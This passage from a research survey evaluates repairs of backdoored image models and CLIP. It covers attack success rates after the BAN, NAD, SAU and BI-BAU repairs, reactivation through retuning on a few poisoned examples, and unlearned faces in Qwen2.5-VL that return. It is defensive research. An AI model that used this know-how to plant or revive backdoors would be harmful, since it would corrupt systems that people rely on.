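where $\mu_{\text{trig}}$ and $\mu_{\text{clean}}$ are the average features of triggered and clean images. In a ResNet-18 with a BadNets backdoor, shifting the features of clean CIFAR-10 images along $d$ raised the average probability of the attacker's class from about 7% to nearly 100%. They then searched for small pixel changes that move an image's features in this direction and make the model choose the attacker's class.

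The experiments cover the convolutional networks ResNet-18 and VGG-19 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. In one repair, the defender knew the trigger and fine-tuned the model on triggered images with their correct labels. Most of the clean accuracy survived, and the ASR of the original trigger fell close to chance except with Input-Aware, a trigger that differs from image to image, which the repair did not fully remove. Even when the original trigger no longer worked, alternative patterns often did.

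Two repairs that do not need the trigger gave similar results. BAN fine-tunes the model while disturbing its neurons, and NAD trains it to imitate a clean teacher. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%.

| Trigger | Original, after BAN | Alternative, after BAN | Original, after NAD | Alternative, after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 11.73 | 80.88 | 8.92 | 63.38 |
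| Blended | 9.44 | 87.48 | 7.86 | 79.11 |
| WaNet | 8.58 | 81.96 | 10.37 | 68.06 |
| Input-Aware | 21.13 | 74.22 | 10.43 | 85.02 |

It is unclear how much of this is due to the backdoor. The search makes a new pattern for every image, and such searches can also fool clean classifiers. Abad and colleagues confirmed that the original triggers do nothing to clean models, but they did not run the search on those models. Before any repair, a search that ignored $d$ and aimed only at the attacker's class succeeded on 98% of images for BadNets on CIFAR-10. A single fixed pattern that worked on most images would be better evidence of the backdoor, but Abad and colleagues leave that to future work.

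There is some evidence of that better kind for CLIP. In Abdelraheem and colleagues' repairs, the real and reconstructed triggers are both fixed patterns, but disabling one did not always disable the other.

Abad and colleagues also ran a search that could end in any wrong class. The attacker's class was among the least frequent results, at about 1% for WaNet, so the absence of a bias towards one class doesn't show that a model is clean. InverTune relies on such a bias to identify the target, but it looks for one perturbation that works on many images. This should favour a weakness the images share over the wrong class nearest to each one.

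Abad and colleagues recommend repairs that act on the backdoor's direction in feature space instead of on the trigger. Yu's results suggest that this is hard to do. Yu estimated the direction from pairs of clean and triggered images, about the best information a defender could have, and removed it from the features of a ResNet-18 without changing the weights. This worked for BadNets but left ASR at 68% for WaNet, 89% for Blended and 94% for SIG. The edit changes a prediction only if

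$$m<\delta_t+\delta_o$$

where $m$ is the lead of the attacker's class over the next class in logits, $\delta_t$ is the fall in its own logit and $\delta_o$ is the rise in the best rival's. For those three triggers the lead was usually too large. The direction also nearly coincides with the one that the model uses to recognise real members of the target class, so a stronger edit puts that class at risk.

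### BI-BAU: removal as forgetting

Neural networks tend to lose old skills when they train on new ones. Researchers in continual learning, where a model learns a series of tasks, call this catastrophic forgetting and usually try to prevent it. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* puts it to use. It treats the clean task, the backdoor and the repair as three tasks in sequence, and looks for a third task that makes the model forget the second but not the first. Unlearning is complete, on its definition, if the repaired model $f_u$ matches a clean model $f_c$ on every clean image $x$ and every triggered image $x^t$:

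$$f_u(x)=f_c(x),\qquad f_u(x^t)=f_c(x^t)$$

This definition is stricter than an attack success rate of zero because it also rules out trigger shifting. In a linearised network, the repair comes close to meeting the definition if its gradients are parallel to the weight change that planted the backdoor and at right angles to the weight change for the clean task.

The method, BI-BAU (Blind Inversion-Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning), starts from a small set of clean images. It builds on adversarial unlearning, which alternates between two steps. The inner step finds a small change $\delta$ that makes the model misclassify an image, and the outer step trains the model to give the altered image its true label $y$:

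$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)+\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\Big]$$

Training on the altered images removes the backdoor if they work through it, but if they exploit an unrelated weakness, the backdoor can survive and the model may still lose clean accuracy. BI-BAU therefore steers the inner step towards changes that resemble the backdoor's effect and leave the image's content recognisable. In the outer step, it also discourages changes to the weights that matter most for clean images.

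### Reactivation tests

BI-BAU's evaluation includes two tests devised by other researchers. The first, retuning, briefly trains the repaired model on a few poisoned images mixed with clean ones, then measures the original trigger's ASR again. Clean models resist learning the backdoor this way, so if it returns quickly, the repair must have left some of it in place. The second test uses the repaired model's answers to learn image changes, favouring those that do not work on clean models. The search for alternative triggers did not include this comparison with clean models.

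These are averages over ten attacks on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The BI-BAU row is for the version that does not require knowing the attacker's class.

| Repair | CA | ASR | ASR after retuning | ASR in query-based test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.32 | 97.00 | – | – |
| Real triggered images with true labels | 87.35 | 0.44 | 10.04 | 1.47 |
| ANP (prunes suspicious neurons) | 86.34 | 17.07 | 51.35 | 44.99 |
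| SAU (earlier adversarial unlearning) | 84.42 | 10.83 | 77.73 | 45.74 |
| PAM (earlier method for deeper removal) | 83.14 | 12.86 | 45.18 | 30.72 |
| BI-BAU | 84.18 | 3.91 | 12.48 | 5.75 |

SAU is the clearest warning against trusting ASR. It cut the ASR of BadNets to 3%, and retuning brought it back to 97%.

The repair with real triggered images held up well on average, although Refool's success rate returned to 71% after retuning. Abad and colleagues used nearly the same repair and found that other patterns still worked. These results conflict less than they seem to, because retuning only measures whether the original trigger comes back, and the query-based test discounts weaknesses that clean models share. The 1.47% in that test suggests that ordinary adversarial weakness explains much of what Abad and colleagues found, though the two searches also differ in other ways.

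BI-BAU did almost as well without the trigger, but its settings depend on the attack. The setting that balances removing the backdoor against preserving clean features has one value for five of the ten attacks and other values for the remaining five, whose triggers are harder to separate from clean features. A defender who does not know the attack could not choose the setting this way. The method also did worse on Tiny-ImageNet, where it lowered average clean accuracy from 47.8% to 36.3%, and retuning restored the SIG attack's success rate to 97%.

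The same study also reports the Backdoor Existence Coefficient, which compares a repaired model's activations on triggered images with the backdoored model's, in the neurons most involved in the backdoor. In this study, a backdoored model scores 0.88 and a clean one 0.12. The coefficient predicts reactivation poorly. Models repaired of WaNet with SAU and BI-BAU both scored about 0.18, yet retuning raised ASR to 96% after SAU and 13% after BI-BAU. A model repaired of BadNets with ANP scored 0.62, which looks like a failed repair, but retuning brought its ASR to only 4%.

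### Reactivation on CLIP

BI-BAU has been tested by retuning on CLIP in two forms. In the first, CLIP's ViT-B/32 image encoder was used as an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier. The version of BI-BAU that targets the attacker's class left an average ASR of 3%, which retuning raised to 18%. CA fell from 95.2% to 89.5%. There are no results for other repairs on this model, so it is hard to say whether 18% is good.

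The second experiment tested the full CLIP model on zero-shot ImageNet classification, with BadNets and BadCLIP as the attacks, and compared BI-BAU only with CleanCLIP. After CleanCLIP, retuning raised the ASR of BadNets to 42.70%, while BadCLIP's ASR was 92.12% even before retuning. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* describes BI-BAU's ASR as low for both attacks, before and after retuning, with a marginal loss of CA.

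The comparison may somewhat favor BI-BAU, because the repair used only 50,000 captioned images, a fifth of what the CleanCLIP paper used on OpenAI's model, and CleanCLIP's results depend heavily on its training settings. Still, this is direct evidence from CLIP that a repair can leave behind a backdoor that a few poisoned examples revive.

### Forgotten faces that return

Lin, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*, asked a similar question about knowledge that had not been deliberately planted. They applied 13 unlearning methods to Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that answers questions about images in words, to make it forget the faces of three public figures and remember seven others. They then fine-tuned the unlearned models on part of the forgotten data. The table gives the percentage of test images of the three forgotten figures that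 the model failed to name correctly. The original model failed on 22.67%.

| Method | After unlearning | After retraining on 1% | On 10% | On 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLUG (edits one layer) | 95.67 | 13.00 | 3.33 | 3.00 |
| HFRU (trains the image encoder) | 99.67 | 84.33 | 92.00 | 3.33 |
| Mmunlearner (trains selected weights) | 100.00 | 99.67 | 100.00 | 54.67 |
| Gradient ascent | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 68.33 |

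One per cent is about a dozen images. Gradient ascent looks durable, but it also wiped out the seven faces the model was meant to keep, so it did more general damage than targeted removal.

Retraining on the faces also teaches them to the model again, and Lin and colleagues had no comparison model that had never been trained on them. But a dozen images is very little to learn three faces from, so SLUG had probably hidden most of the knowledge rather than removed it. Fine-tuning on up to 1,000 unrelated images did not bring the names back, although it reduced accuracy on the seven other faces.

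The wording of the question also mattered. After unlearning with SimNPO, the model almost never named the three people, but it still answered yes about 85% of the time when Lin and colleagues asked whether a picture showed a particular one of them. After several methods, including SLUG, hints about a person's profession also led the model to give some of the names again.

Faces are not triggers, and Qwen2.5-VL is built differently from CLIP, but if repaired backdoors behave the same way, later fine-tuning on unrelated clean data should be fairly safe. The main danger would be fine-tuning on data that still contains some of the poison, which is a realistic risk for a defender who has found only part of it.

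### What UBT and TBAR have faced

The published evaluations of UBT and TBAR measure clean accuracy and the ASR of the attacker's own trigger. Neither appears to include retuning, the query-based test or a search for alternative triggers, and neither appears to report triggered accuracy or accuracy on clean images of the target class. TBAR's trials with reconstructed triggers partly test whether removal based on one trigger pattern also works on another. UBT failed to remove BadCLIP++, a backdoor trained to withstand later changes to the weights.

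Results for the repair with real triggered images do not apply to UBT or TBAR, because that repair teaches the model the correct labels. UBT and TBAR only weaken the model's tendency to give the attacker's answer, so trigger shifting can occur more easily. Measuring triggered accuracy would take almost no extra work, since the ASR test already runs triggered ImageNet images through the repaired model and their true labels are known.

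Retuning would be especially informative for TBAR, which subtracts the weight change from training on triggered pairs. Retuning trains on the same kind of pair, so it should push the weights back in roughly the direction that TBAR removed. But a clean CLIP model also learns a backdoor from 1,500 poisoned pairs in a few passes, so the test would have to measure how much faster the backdoor returns in the repaired model than it forms in the clean one.
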